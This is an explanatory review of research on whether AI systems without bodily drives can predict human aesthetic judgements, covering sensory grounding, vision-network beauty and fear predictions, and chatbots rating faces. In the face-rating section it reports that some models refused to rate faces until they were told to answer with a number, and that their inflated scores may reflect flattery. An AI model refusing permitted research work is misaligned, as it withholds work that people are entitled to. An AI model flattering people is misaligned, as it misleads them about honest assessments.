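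It is hard to say how much the images themselves helped, because newer models that accept images also tend to be larger and better at reasoning. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem by comparing models they judged to be similar in size. They had four OpenAI models rate 3,611 words from 0 to 5 for each of six senses, again including interoception. The ratings from GPT-4 and GPT-4o both agreed strongly with people's, but GPT-4o did no better than GPT-4, although it could also process sound and video. Since GPT-4 already accepted images, this result is evidence about adding other kinds of input and doesn't contradict Xu's finding about vision. Lee and colleagues also found that the models tended to give high ratings for too many senses at once and to rely on loose associations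 between words.

Some of the shortfall may be easy to fix. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance on this kind of task. The models learned more about how people answer questions on touch and smell, which is all they need to predict the answers, without acquiring either sense.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, examined how a model comes to connect a word with a scene. They trained small models from scratch on transcripts of people talking with children, which also describe what was going on at the time. The models received "book" in a scene description and "book" in speech as two unrelated tokens, so they had to learn that the two go together. The researchers then measured how much a matching scene helped a model predict the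 spoken word:

gain = average of log [ P(word | matching scene) / P(word | other scene) ]

If a model gives "book" a probability of 0.20 after a scene with a book in it and 0.05 after a scene with a toy, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A gain of zero would mean that the scene made no difference. The gain became positive with training, and simple counts of which tokens occur together could not fully explain it. The researchers traced it to the middle layers of the network, where some components pass information from the scene to the point where the model predicts the word. They found a similar pattern when they replaced the descriptions with photographs.

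So models can learn such connections without specific training to do so. But connecting a word to an image is not yet referential grounding by Coelho Mollo and Millière's definitions, and the scenes in the first experiment were themselves text. The method also needs something that can appear in a scene, such as a book or a cake, and a photograph can't show the viewer's appetite.

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that one of the clearest differences between language models and people concerns inner states. The researchers gave 21 models tasks that psychologists had previously given to people. One task was to list four properties or situations that an abstract noun brings to mind. For "art", the answers might include a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers sorted the answers for 293 nouns into four categories: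 sensation and movement, inner states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. They then compared the kinds of answer that models and people gave for each noun. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer inner states and emotions.

The models did much better in a second task that asked about such things directly. They rated how strongly they associated 751 nouns with 14 dimensions, including colour, taste or smell, emotion and morality. The best model reached a correlation of about 0.76, against an estimated 0.87 for people. On the 93 nouns that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level in rating but only 32% in listing. Larger models were better at rating but no better at listing.

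Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover these dimensions on request but don't draw on them as people do. Part of the gap may come from the later training that turns models into chatbots, since models without it were moderately closer to people. In two small Gemma models, the researchers also found features, patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for something, that tracked human ratings of most dimensions, often with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. When they strengthened the feature for inner states, the model mentioned inner states more often.

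An aesthetic scorer's job resembles the rating task because someone has already chosen the questions. Low scores on the listing task are more worrying for a system that has to decide what matters about a picture or a meal. If it rarely mentions how people feel, it may leave out the aspects of taste that come from bodily drives, even though it could have rated them fairly well.

### What people born blind know about appearance

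Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, consider language models a tool for separating what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. People blind from birth offer another way to do this, because they hear sighted people talk about appearances all their lives but never see any.

Armin Saysani, Michael Corballis and Paul Corballis (2018) asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar pairs of colours are from their names alone, and used the judgements to draw a map for each group, with similar colours close together. The maps were broadly alike, with the colours roughly in a circle, as Isaac Newton arranged them. But blind people differed more from one another than sighted people did, and some had a less orderly arrangement than others. A person can learn that orange lies between red and yellow without seeing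 any of the three, much as the text-only models did.

Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) tested what people know about how animals look. They asked 20 people blind from birth and two groups of sighted people (20 and 35 people) to rank animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people agreed substantially, though not perfectly, about everything except colour.

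Blind and sighted people disagreed most about animals' colour, although colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to describe, judging by how consistently they put it into words. Blind people seemed to infer much of what they knew about an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and how it lived. They might reason that a bat has fur because it is a mammal, and that it is shaped like a bird because it flies. This works poorly for colour, since someone who knows that flamingos are wading birds can't infer that they are pink.

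A later study from the same laboratory (Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups had the same understanding of how colour works. They thought two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars are, and they applied the same reasoning to objects the researchers had made up. People seem to learn how colour works from conversation more reliably than they learn the colours of particular things.

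Language models probably have the opposite strengths. They have read far more descriptions than any blind person could hear, so they easily learn arbitrary facts such as the colour of flamingos. Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan (2019) showed that statistics about which words occur in similar contexts could predict some of the judgements that blind and sighted people made in the animal study. Kim and her colleagues replied that both people and such models need inference to learn about appearance from language.

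These studies concern what things look like, not whether they look good. A blind person who knows that a peacock has a long, patterned train can also learn that people admire it. But to predict how people would rank ten peacocks, she would need much finer information, which sighted people rarely put into words. An AI system that takes in photographs has that information but lacks the response of a viewer with a body.

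### Judging a body by touch

In Western countries, men tend to prefer women whose waists are narrow relative to their hips, and people often attribute this preference to what men see in magazines and films. Johan Karremans, Willem Frankenhuis and Sander Arons (2010) asked 19 men who had been blind from birth to feel two female mannequins and rate how attractive each one was. One mannequin had a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.70 and the other had a ratio of 0.84. The blind men preferred the one with the lower ratio. Sighted men did too, and their preference was stronger.

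Men can therefore develop this preference without ever seeing a woman. The study doesn't establish how. They may have inherited a tendency to find the shape attractive, or they may have picked it up from conversation or from touching partners. The preference was weaker among blind men, which suggests that seeing bodies strengthens it. Because the study used only two mannequins, the men may also have been responding to something other than the ratio, such as a slimmer waist.

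These men lacked sight but still had the drive, and they formed a similar preference through touch. This fits the view that desire helps to shape what men find attractive, whichever sense they use. An image model is nearly the reverse case, with detailed visual information about bodies but no desire. The study gives no reason to think that such a model would develop the preference on its own, though the model could still learn it from men's ratings.

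### Music without pleasure

People with specific musical anhedonia get little or no pleasure from music but enjoy other things normally. Ernest Mas-Herrero and colleagues (2014) compared three groups of ten students whose questionnaire answers indicated low, average or high enjoyment of music. All the students could perceive music normally, and the low group could recognise the emotions a piece expresses.

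The students rated their pleasure while listening to music that people generally find pleasant, and the researchers recorded their heart rate and sweating. The low group reported little pleasure and lacked the usual bodily signs of emotion. The students then played a game in which they could win or lose money by responding quickly. The low group reacted like everyone else, so their lack of pleasure did not extend to all rewards. Noelia Martínez-Molina and colleagues (2016) later scanned the brains of 45 students in three similar groups. In those with musical anhedonia, music produced less activity than usual in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, but winning money produced a normal response. Activity in this region was also less closely linked to activity in the part of the brain that processes sound.

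A listener can evidently tell that a piece is sad or joyful without being moved by it, so a system with no feelings could plausibly learn to label the emotions in music accurately. This is weaker evidence about beauty. The students rated how much pleasure they felt, so those who didn't feel it gave low ratings. The researchers didn't ask them to predict which pieces other people would find beautiful. Someone with musical anhedonia might do that well after years of hearing friends talk about music, but she would be reporting her friends' taste rather than her own.

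Musical anhedonia also differs from the absence of a bodily drive, because people don't need music as they need food. The students presumably got hungry like anyone else, but they got no pleasure from music. If beauty is a kind of pleasure, they are closer to an AI system, at least with regard to music, than a person without sexual desire is.

### Attraction without sexual desire

Asexual people feel little or no sexual attraction to others. Anthony Bogaert (2004) analysed a survey of more than 18,000 people in Britain, about 1% of whom said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. Many asexual people describe what they call aesthetic attraction, a pleasure in how someone looks without any wish for sex. Some of the 102 asexual people in Kristin Scherrer's (2008) online survey described their attraction to others this way.

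Their reports support Burke's observation that people can love beauty without lust, and they are stronger evidence for it than the experiment in which heterosexual men rated male faces as attractive. Those men desired women, and that desire might have helped form the sense of beauty they used to judge male faces. A person who has never been sexually attracted to anyone is less likely to have acquired a sense of beauty in that way.

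But the reports leave several questions open. People who answer such surveys have usually thought a good deal about their identity, and "aesthetic attraction" is a term asexual communities use to make sense of their experience. People who say they find some people beautiful may also not rank faces as others do. Even if asexual people did give the usual rankings, they could have learned some of them from films, advertisements and friends, as a machine learns from ratings.

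People who feel no sexual attraction can still have other parts of the sexual drive. Some asexual people masturbate, for example. Lori Brotto and Morag Yule (2011) showed an erotic film to 38 women, seven of them asexual, and measured their physical arousal. The asexual women's bodies responded much as the other women's did, although the film didn't increase their feelings of sexual attraction. With so few asexual women, the comparison is only suggestive, but it raises the possibility that the body's sexual responses still influence what some asexual people find beautiful. Mating could also have shaped an asexual person's sense of beauty through evolution, because they inherited that sense from ancestors who chose mates.

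All the people in these studies have bodies, and each group can draw on experience related to what it lacks. Someone born blind can feel the shape of a cup, and someone who doesn't enjoy music may know from food or friendship what enjoyment is. An asexual person may have felt hunger, fear or romantic love. In Harnad's terms, they can understand the missing experience as people understand a zebra from a description, by combining things they already know. A language model has been trained on far more descriptions of hunger and desire than any of them has read, but it has no drive of its own to build on.

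## Photographs scored by networks that only see

A network trained only on photographs has even less information about bodily drives than a language model, since nothing in its training describes hunger or desire. Conwell and colleagues, whose predictions of beauty ratings are discussed above, used such networks to study how much of people's feeling about a picture depends on seeing alone.

Many psychologists think that such a feeling combines perception, changes in the body and interpretation. For example, someone sees a bear in a forest, her heart speeds up, and she interprets her racing heart as fear of the bear. Researchers cannot switch off a person's body to test what perception does without it. But a vision network performs something like perception and has no body, so any predictions it makes about people's feelings must come from the picture.

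### From a network's activity to a rating

Conwell and colleagues tested 180 networks, 160 of them purely visual, and nobody had trained any of them to predict feelings. When a network processes a photograph, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. For each layer, the researchers fitted a formula of this form:

predicted rating = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b

The f's are the layer's numbers for the picture. Fitting sets the weights (the w's) and the constant b so that the predictions are close to people's average ratings. The researchers call this formula a decoder. Fitting it does not change the network itself.

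People had rated 900 photographs for arousal, valence and beauty, and a second set of 562 pictures, which included faces, landscapes, buildings and art, for beauty only. A network layer may produce thousands of numbers for each picture, so an unrestricted formula fitted to only 900 pictures could memorise their ratings. To guard against this, the researchers compressed the longest lists to 5,830 numbers, penalised large weights and tested each formula on a picture left out of the fitting.

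Squaring the correlation between predicted and actual ratings gives the share of the variation between pictures that the predictions account for. To allow for the noise ceiling, which they measure as the split-half reliability, the researchers divide by its square:

explainable variance explained = (correlation)² / (reliability)²

For beauty in the larger set, the average correlation was 0.746 and the reliability was 0.989. Dividing the square of the first by the square of the second gives 0.57, so the average network accounted for 57% of the differences in beauty ratings that a perfect model could have predicted. The table gives the averages for 72 object-recognition networks. Its last column gives the percentage of individual raters who matched the group's average less closely than the networks' predictions did.

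| Ratings | Correlation | Reliability | Explainable variance explained | Raters the networks beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal, 900 pictures | 0.688 | 0.963 | 0.51 | 78% |
| Valence, 900 pictures | 0.663 | 0.992 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Beauty, 900 pictures | 0.746 | 0.989 | 0.57 | 74% |
| Beauty, 562 pictures | 0.671 | 0.862 | 0.61 | 100% |

The networks beat few people on valence, partly because people agree closely about which pictures are pleasant. The best purely visual network, trained on 14 million labelled images, explained an average of about 73% of the explainable variance across the four rows.

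Untrained networks did far worse. The researchers compared each of the 72 networks with a copy that had the same structure but random settings, and no copy matched its trained version on any rating. The deepest layers, which do the most processing, generally predicted best. Among 24 networks of one design that had learned different tasks from the same pictures, those that recognised objects and scenes predicted feelings best.

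These results suggest that the networks simply detect guns and puppies, and the decoder learns that people dislike guns and like puppies. Conwell and colleagues partly address this explanation by testing 22 networks trained on photographs without labels. These did just as well, with an average correlation of 0.688, compared with 0.685 for networks trained with labels. But the researchers acknowledge that a network can learn categories without being told their names, so the explanation may still be largely right.

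*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* provides similar evidence. Some units in an object-recognition network responded selectively to emotional pictures, although nobody had trained the network on emotion. Strengthening these units improved the network's emotion recognition more than strengthening random units did. An untrained version of the network had no such units.

### What training on language adds

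OpenAI's CLIP networks learn to match pictures with their captions. The best of them explained 87% of the explainable variance, compared with 73% for the best purely visual network. The gain looked especially large for art, though those estimates were very uncertain.

CLIP had also trained on 400 million captioned pictures, far more than most of the other networks, so the gain may not come from language. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of language from that of the amount of training data by comparing networks that had all trained on the same 15 million pictures. For beauty ratings, networks that learned only by matching captions did no better on average than networks that learned only from the pictures. Networks that did both explained about 7 percentage points more than those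 that used pictures alone. Language seems to help a little, but much of CLIP's advantage probably comes from the pictures it trained on.

The researchers also tested how well a photograph's beauty ratings can be predicted from a description in words. They had a program caption each photograph, then predicted the ratings from a language model's representation of the caption. Their first captions explained 39% of the explainable variance, and the best combination of captions and language model explained about 60%. A network that processed the photographs themselves explained 83%. Better captions might narrow this gap, as the researchers point out, and people could probably have written better ones.

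Captions might also help because, as Conwell and colleagues note, a caption such as "a picture of a beautiful sunset" already contains someone's judgement. CLIP has presumably trained on many such captions, so it may have learned some of what people find beautiful directly from their words.

### Where the preferences come from

Conwell and colleagues conclude that perception can account for most of the average person's feeling about a picture, and that visual experience may shape feelings more than many theories allow. They also question the common view that valence and arousal are basic bodily feelings while beauty requires thought, because the networks predicted all three, and predicted beauty slightly better than the other two.

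The main difficulty with this conclusion is that the decoder learns from human ratings. If someone reversed every rating, so that the photographs people found most beautiful had the lowest scores, refitting the decoder would reverse the sign of every weight, and its predictions would correlate with the reversed ratings at exactly 0.746. So the network's activity separates the photographs people like from the ones they dislike, but the decoder has to learn from people which group is which.

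Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues offer a partial answer, which they call representational sufficiency. The decoder only adds up weighted numbers from the network, so if it predicts well, the network must already contain most of the information it needs in an accessible form. The brain may need to do little more than this weighting to turn sight into a judgement of beauty. This inference about information is reasonable, but it does not explain why people have the weights they have. Drives may be a large part of the reason, since the raters' appetites and fears had already influenced the ratings used to fit the decoder.

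One of the study's tests supports this reading. If the networks contained a general measure of beauty, a decoder fitted to one kind of picture should work on others. A decoder fitted to landscapes in one set predicted ratings of landscapes in the other with a correlation of about 0.45. But a decoder fitted to the beauty of faces barely predicted ratings in the set of 900 photographs, with an average correlation of 0.06. The decoder apparently has to learn what people like about faces separately from what they like about other things.

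Some vision-language models will rate a picture when asked, without a fitted decoder. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) found that the best of them gave valence ratings that came close to the limit set by how much people agree with each other. However, these models were trained on human writing, so they have also learned from people's judgements.

Human preferences may also enter through the choice of photographs. Rusnak (2025), in *Representing Beauty*, points out that people mostly photograph and upload things they think look good. Even a network trained without labels therefore learns from pictures that people selected partly for beauty. Rusnak also found that different networks represent beautiful photographs more similarly than ugly ones, and takes this as evidence that beauty has an objective basis. But the networks might instead agree because, for example, they trained on many more conventional,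 attractive photographs than unattractive ones.

Conwell and colleagues treat the networks' training pictures as a stand-in for the visual experience people get from living in the world. They found that networks trained only on indoor scenes predicted feelings less well, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Human selection of the pictures could also have contributed, and their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

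### What the average leaves out

The results above are for group averages. When the researchers fitted decoders to one person's ratings at a time, the average correlation for beauty fell from 0.75 to 0.43. For the most predictable person it was 0.67, and for the least predictable it was slightly below zero. The decoders did better with people whose taste was closer to the group's, even though everyone had rated about the same number of pictures. Some of the drop is probably noise, since one person's ratings are less reliable than an average across a hundred people. But an unusual taste may also depend on things these networks don't represent in a form a simple formula can use.

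Averaging also hides the effects of drives that vary from day to day, as in the earlier example of hungry and well-fed people choosing between a cake and a salad. Nobody recorded or varied the raters' bodily states, so the study cannot show that beauty is causally independent of drives.

The body may help produce a rating even when the picture alone predicts that rating well. Suppose a picture reliably makes people's hearts race, and they report strong feelings because their hearts are racing. A network could learn to predict the report directly from the picture. Its success would show that the bodily reaction is predictable, but people might still need the reaction in order to feel anything.

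### Fear of spiders

Fear is a good test of this because few people would deny that it involves the body. In *SpiderNets*, Pegler, Steyrl and colleagues (2025) used 313 pictures, most of them showing spiders. People who were afraid of spiders, 148 in all, had rated pictures from 0 (no fear) to 100 (extreme fear). The researchers took four vision networks, replaced the final part of each with a small new network that outputs a fear score, and trained it on the average ratings from half of the people. They then tested it on new pictures against the average ratings from the other half.

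The best network's predictions were off by 9.8 points on average and accounted for 61% of the variation between pictures. Averaging its predictions over repeated training runs raised this to 66%. The ceiling was about 97%, so fear of spiders was roughly as predictable as beauty had been. When Pegler and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only the new part, the best result rose only from 60% to 61%. The best network had learned from pictures without labels, so it could make most of the necessary visual distinctions before it received any fear ratings.

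A bodiless network can accurately predict how people with spider phobia will rate their fear of a picture, but this probably doesn't mean that their fear comes mainly from perception. More plausibly, spiders frighten these people so reliably that a network can predict their reports without modelling what happens in their bodies. The same could be true of beauty. The study also illustrates how bodily drives affect what a network learns through the labels. If the researchers had used ratings from people who don't fear spiders, the same networks would have learned to give nearly every picture a low score.

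A defender of Conwell and colleagues could reply that reporting fear is different from having a bodily reaction. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019) found some evidence for this in *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*. They asked people how much they feared 30 kinds of animal, then scanned their brains and measured how much their skin sweated while they looked at pictures of the animals. Across the 30 kinds, average fear and average sweating correlated at only 0.43. Activity in the amygdala and insula predicted sweating better than it predicted reported fear, while the reverse was true of some frontal regions.

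This reply is partly convincing, although some of the mismatch may arise because the participants rated their fear before seeing the pictures. It also limits what networks like those in *SpiderNets* can be said to predict, because they were trained on what people say about their fear, which is an imperfect guide to what their bodies are doing.

Predicting amygdala activity from pictures has proved difficult. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (Jang and Kragel, 2025) used EmoNet, a vision network that Kragel had earlier retrained to sort pictures into 20 categories of feeling. The categories include craving, sexual desire and horror, and the network could reliably identify 11 of the 20, according to CU Boulder's *computer system knows how you feel* (2019). Jang and Kragel used EmoNet's activity to predict the brain activity of 20 people watching a romantic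 comedy. The predictions correlated with amygdala activity at about 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the early visual areas. Brain scans are noisy, so these numbers understate what the network captures, but it clearly predicted activity in visual regions better.

In *SpiderNets*, the best network's typical error rose from 9.8 points to 25.8 when Pegler and colleagues used it to predict individual ratings instead of averages. It was also less accurate for the most and least frightening pictures, probably because the set contained few of either. Some of the largest errors involved unusual pictures, such as one of jewellery shaped like a golden spider.

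In another test, the researchers generated images to push one network's fear score as high as possible. An ordinary object-recognition network classified most of them as tarantulas. The predicted fear averaged 157 on a scale that stops at 100, but the researchers didn't ask anyone whether the images were frightening.

### The cost of seeing

Another explanation for the networks' success also involves the body. Tang, Cunningham and Walther (2025), in *Less is more*, propose that people like pictures that take less energy to process. The visual system uses a large share of the brain's energy, so pleasure in easily processed sights might have helped human ancestors save energy. The need to save energy would then be a bodily cause of liking, though a less familiar one than hunger or fear.

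The researchers tested the idea by counting how many units became active when an object-recognition network processed each of 4,914 pictures. People tended to prefer the pictures that activated fewer units, with a correlation of −0.16. When the researchers gave each layer its own weight, activity levels accounted for 13% of the variation in liking. They also used brain scans of four people who had viewed the pictures, and found that liking fell slightly as activity rose in most of the visual areas they examined. The strongest of these correlations was −0.10.

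These effects are small. A correlation of −0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, and 396 of 1,000 untrained networks also showed a significant negative correlation. *Sparsity in an artificial neural network predicts beauty* reports that the relationship between efficient processing and beauty can change direction between layers. Efficient processing may contribute to liking, but it cannot explain most of what the decoders predict.

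### Rooms and buildings

Yonekura, Kohda and colleagues (2026), in *Organization of Valence and Arousal in Vision–Language Representations of Built Environments*, tested pictures that have less to do with sex or danger. They collected 1,544 photographs of places such as homes, offices, shrines and factories, leaving out any with people in them. About 120 Japanese adults rated each one for valence, and about 120 others rated it for arousal. A simple formula fitted to CLIP's activity accounted for 87% of the variation in valence and 81% in arousal. The corresponding figures for a purely visual network of similar design were 78% and 75%.

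These results are better than most of those for the 900 general photographs, but the studies differ too much to compare directly. For instance, the raters here all came from one country, and the pictures were less varied.

Yonekura and colleagues compared the two sets by checking whether pictures that are close together in CLIP's representation also have similar ratings. The match was closer for the rooms and buildings on valence, and for the general photographs on arousal. The researchers suggest that the arousal result arises because the general set contains violent, sexual and threatening scenes. They call this explanation speculative, but it fits the spider results. A network without drives may still do well on pictures that arouse them in people, because these pictures often show things it can easily recognise, such as a snake or a naked body, and many people react to them in similar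 ways.

Photographs also leave out much of what the body contributes to liking a place. Yonekura and colleagues note that people move through real buildings and experience them with several senses. Someone who has just come in from the snow may love a shabby room because it is warm, but a photograph of the room doesn't show the temperature, and the people who rated the photograph were not cold.

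## Faces, sexual attraction and individual taste

If an AI system can't learn some part of human taste because it lacks bodily drives, the failure should show up with faces, since sexual desire is the drive people most often use to explain why faces are beautiful. Researchers have also collected more than a million ratings of faces and often know each rater's sex and sexual preference.

### What makes a face attractive

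Grandas and colleagues review decades of research and find broad agreement that averageness, symmetry, youth and signs of health make a face attractive. Averageness means closeness to the average shape of many faces, so an average face may be better-looking than most. People also tend to prefer feminine features in women and faces that are neither very masculine nor very feminine in men.

Some of these features have weaker support than others. In many experiments, researchers used software to make a face more symmetrical or more masculine, then asked people which version they preferred. In *Further evidence that averageness and femininity, rather than symmetry and masculinity*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that such experiments show which features people can use to judge faces, but that people may use different ones when faces vary in many ways at once. They instead asked 400 heterosexual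 men and women to rate unaltered photographs from 1 to 7. Each person rated either 50 white men or 50 white women.

The researchers located 132 points on each face. From these they calculated how far its shape was from the average for its sex, how much it differed from its mirror image, and how masculine or feminine it was. Holding the other measures constant, a face one standard deviation further from the average scored about 0.26 points lower. A woman's face one standard deviation more masculine scored 0.54 points lower, but masculinity made almost no difference to men's scores. Symmetry had no clear effect on scores for either sex. Lee and colleagues describe the effects they found as quite weak, and suggest that skin and signs of body weight may also matter.

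Male and female raters did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave averageness or femininity. The female raters were heterosexual, so they presumably didn't desire the women in the photographs, but they seem to have judged them by much the same features as the men did.

*Facial attractiveness*, a review that explains facial preferences by their value in choosing mates, reports that two people's ratings typically correlate at 0.3 to 0.5, and that judgements are more alike than different across sexes, sexual orientations, ethnic groups and ages. Rhodes (2006), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, cites agreement between cultures and preferences that appear early in childhood. But these findings also fit the explanation that average faces are easier for the visual system to process. Lee and colleagues consider it an open question which explanation is right. If ease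 of processing is the reason, people might like average faces even if they had never felt sexual desire.

Standards of attractiveness also vary between cultures. Americans like straight, square teeth, but this preference is not one that evolution gave everyone. Grandas and colleagues describe the Aka, many of whom shape their teeth into points. An Aka woman told a researcher that people with unshaped teeth look like chimpanzees. *Modeling individual preferences reveals that face beauty is not universally perceived* presents a separate model of the faces that each of 80 people found attractive, and reports differences between cultures as well as between individuals. Dolan (2025), in *New attractiveness research reveals surprising preference for femininity in men’s faces*, reports on a study in which preferences for feminine or masculine faces varied with both culture and sexual orientation.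 None of the groups showed much preference for masculine men.

### Whether a rating measures desire

On average, people rate women's faces as more attractive than men's. A team led by Eugen Wassiliwizky found this in 1.5 million ratings by more than 28,500 people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Women's Faces Are Rated More Attractive than Men's Worldwide* (2026). Differences in facial femininity or masculinity explained a substantial part of the gap, but not all of it. The gap disappeared when people rated themselves. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region where the gap was not statistically significant, according to ZME Science.

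*The Perception of Male Beauty* (2026), from the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, reports that heterosexual women rate women's faces higher than men's, and that the gap is particularly large when they do the rating. The opposite would be expected if ratings mainly measured sexual desire. Wassiliwizky argues that researchers may have been wrong to treat attractiveness ratings as a measure of whom people want as a partner, and that the ratings may reflect a more general sense of beauty. In ZME Science, he also raised the possibility that some women feel uncomfortable giving men high scores because they know researchers will examine their answers. In that case, women's ratings would understate their attraction to men.

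The effort people make to look at a face depends more clearly on desire. *Sex specificity in the reward value of facial attractiveness* reports an experiment with 520 people, divided equally into heterosexual men, homosexual men, heterosexual women and homosexual women. The researchers measured how rewarding each face was by the key presses people made in response to it. In all four groups, people found faces more rewarding when they were of the preferred sex, especially if the faces were attractive. A model that predicted ratings perfectly could therefore still predict these key presses badly if it had no data on which sex each person preferred.

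### Four models rate 102 faces

Grandas and colleagues used a public set of 102 photographs of men and women with neutral expressions. In earlier work, 2,513 people had rated the faces from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average). The researchers had GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20 rate the faces on the same scale. Each model saw one face at a time, with no memory of the others. The companies that make these models have since released stronger ones, which may rate faces differently.

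Three of the four models had a rank agreement of between 0.74 and 0.76 with the average human rating, and Grok's was 0.58. A typical person's agreement with the average of the other people was 0.59, so those three models reproduced the group's ranking better than most of its members did. The models agreed with one another more closely than with individual people.

The models' actual scores were much less accurate. On average, they rated the faces as better-looking than average (4.71), while people rated them as worse (3.02). The models' scores also covered a narrower range. The table gives each model's mean score and how much higher it rated women's faces than men's, after adjusting for age and ethnicity.

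| Rater | Mean score | Women's faces scored higher by | Ratings averaged per face |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 0.65 | 1 per person |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.22 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.14 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.12 | 41 |

A lack of sexual desire for women can't explain why the models show a smaller gap between their ratings of women's and men's faces, because heterosexual women desire men and still show the gap. Grandas and colleagues suggest that companies' training may discourage models from ranking people by sex or ethnicity but not by age. The results fit this explanation fairly well. The models lowered their scores for older faces about as much as people did, but they rated Black faces, relative to white ones, 0.34 to 0.44 points higher than people did. However, the set contained only about 13 Black faces, and the researchers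 did not test the training explanation directly.

Training on people's preferences may also explain the high scores, since people may prefer answers that flatter. No model gave a face the lowest score, and in early trials some refused to rate faces until the researchers told them to reply only with a number. If politeness is the cause, the models have learned how people like others to talk about faces as well as which faces people like. But most models avoided the highest score too, so they may just tend to avoid the ends of a scale. They may also be rating faces against a different average, because they trained on many poorly lit and badly posed photographs.

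All five authors work for Qoves, a company that sells personalised beauty advice and might benefit from evidence that general chatbots overrate faces. The researchers partly address this concern by registering their plan in advance, using public human ratings and publishing their analysis code, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

The averaging of the models' ratings is a more technical problem. Each person rated a face once, whereas the researchers averaged each model's scores over several runs, which removes much of the random variation. The standard correction for measurement error gives a rough idea of how well a single run would have done:

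single-run agreement ≈ averaged agreement × √(single-run reliability / averaged reliability)

GPT's individual runs had a reliability of 0.79, which averaging raised to about 0.96. With a single run, its agreement with people would fall from about 0.75 to 0.68. Gemini's would fall to about 0.64, still above the typical person's 0.59. Grok's runs varied so much that its agreement would fall from 0.58 to about 0.34. Averaging therefore raises Grok's agreement a great deal but probably doesn't explain why the other models did so well.

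### Agreement with people who desire men, women or both

Of the people who rated the faces, 56% were attracted mainly to men, 34% mainly to women and 10% to both sexes. The models' ratings matched those of all three groups about equally well. When Grandas and colleagues divided people further by age and sex, the models' pooled ratings best matched those of women aged 17 to 22 who were attracted to both sexes (0.49), and least matched those of men aged 23 to 30 who were attracted to men (0.40). The second group had only 40 men, and the researchers did not test the difference between the two figures.

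The small differences in how well the models match each group are some evidence that the models haven't just picked up the taste of, say, heterosexual men. If desire strongly affected how people rate faces, people attracted to women would rate most women's faces above most men's, and people attracted to men would do the reverse. A model that had learned mainly from one of these groups would then match that group better. The small differences also fit Wassiliwizky's view that people rate beauty in much the same way whomever they desire.

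But a model can agree equally with two groups that disagree with each other. If two groups' ratings were unrelated, a model that averaged them would still correlate with each at about 0.71. This is a real possibility here, because the models separated men's and women's faces so little. Grandas and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why most of the models agreed slightly more with people attracted to both sexes than with people attracted to men. Someone attracted to both may not strongly favour the faces of one sex, so their ranking would resemble the models' whatever their reasons for it.

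The comparison also provides little evidence about people who feel no sexual attraction, who would be the closest human counterpart to a system without desire. Only 0.3% of the raters, about eight people, said they were attracted to neither sex, too few for a separate analysis. The study did not vary the raters' desire, so the results can't rule out a causal effect. Preferences that people of every orientation share could also still depend on desire historically.

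### How much of taste in faces is private

If someone rates each face only once, researchers can't tell whether an unusual rating reflects her own taste or a moment's carelessness. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, therefore had people rate the same pictures twice, a week apart. Their 95 participants, all heterosexual women, rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings. Half of the women gave their own opinions.

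The method, which Johannes Hönekopp introduced in 2006, divides the variation in ratings into parts. Some faces score higher with nearly everyone, and the variation this produces, V(face), measures shared taste. A woman may also consistently like a particular face more than others do, and the variation from such preferences, V(woman × face), measures private taste. Ratings that change from one week to the next count mostly as error. The private share is then

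private share = V(woman × face) / (V(woman × face) + V(face))

For the women giving their own opinions, the private share was 0.677 / (0.677 + 1.179), or 36%. Some women scored every face higher than others did. Counting this as a difference in taste, not just in how they used the scale, raises the private share to 44%. Leder and colleagues summarise the two figures as about 40%, leaving 60% for shared taste. For abstract paintings, the private share was about 75%.

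Grandas and colleagues attribute the 60–40 split to Hönekopp as well, but Leder and colleagues say he found roughly equal shares overall. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* also says Hönekopp found that only about half of the stable variation was shared, and that the figure depended considerably on how varied the faces were. The formula shows why. If Leder and colleagues had used only good-looking men, V(face) might have fallen from 1.179 to 0.4. With the same amount of private taste, the private share would then have risen to 63%. Someone choosing among people she already finds attractive may therefore rely on private taste much more than the 40% figure suggests.

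These figures also imply a limit on how well a model can predict one woman's ratings if it gives everyone the same scores. Even if it captured the women's shared taste perfectly, its scores would correlate with her ratings at only about 0.71 for faces and 0.43 for paintings. A model that also captured her private taste could reach about 0.89 for faces and 0.86 for paintings, with the rest of the variation coming mostly from inconsistency in her own ratings. Personalisation could therefore help with faces, but far more with abstract art.

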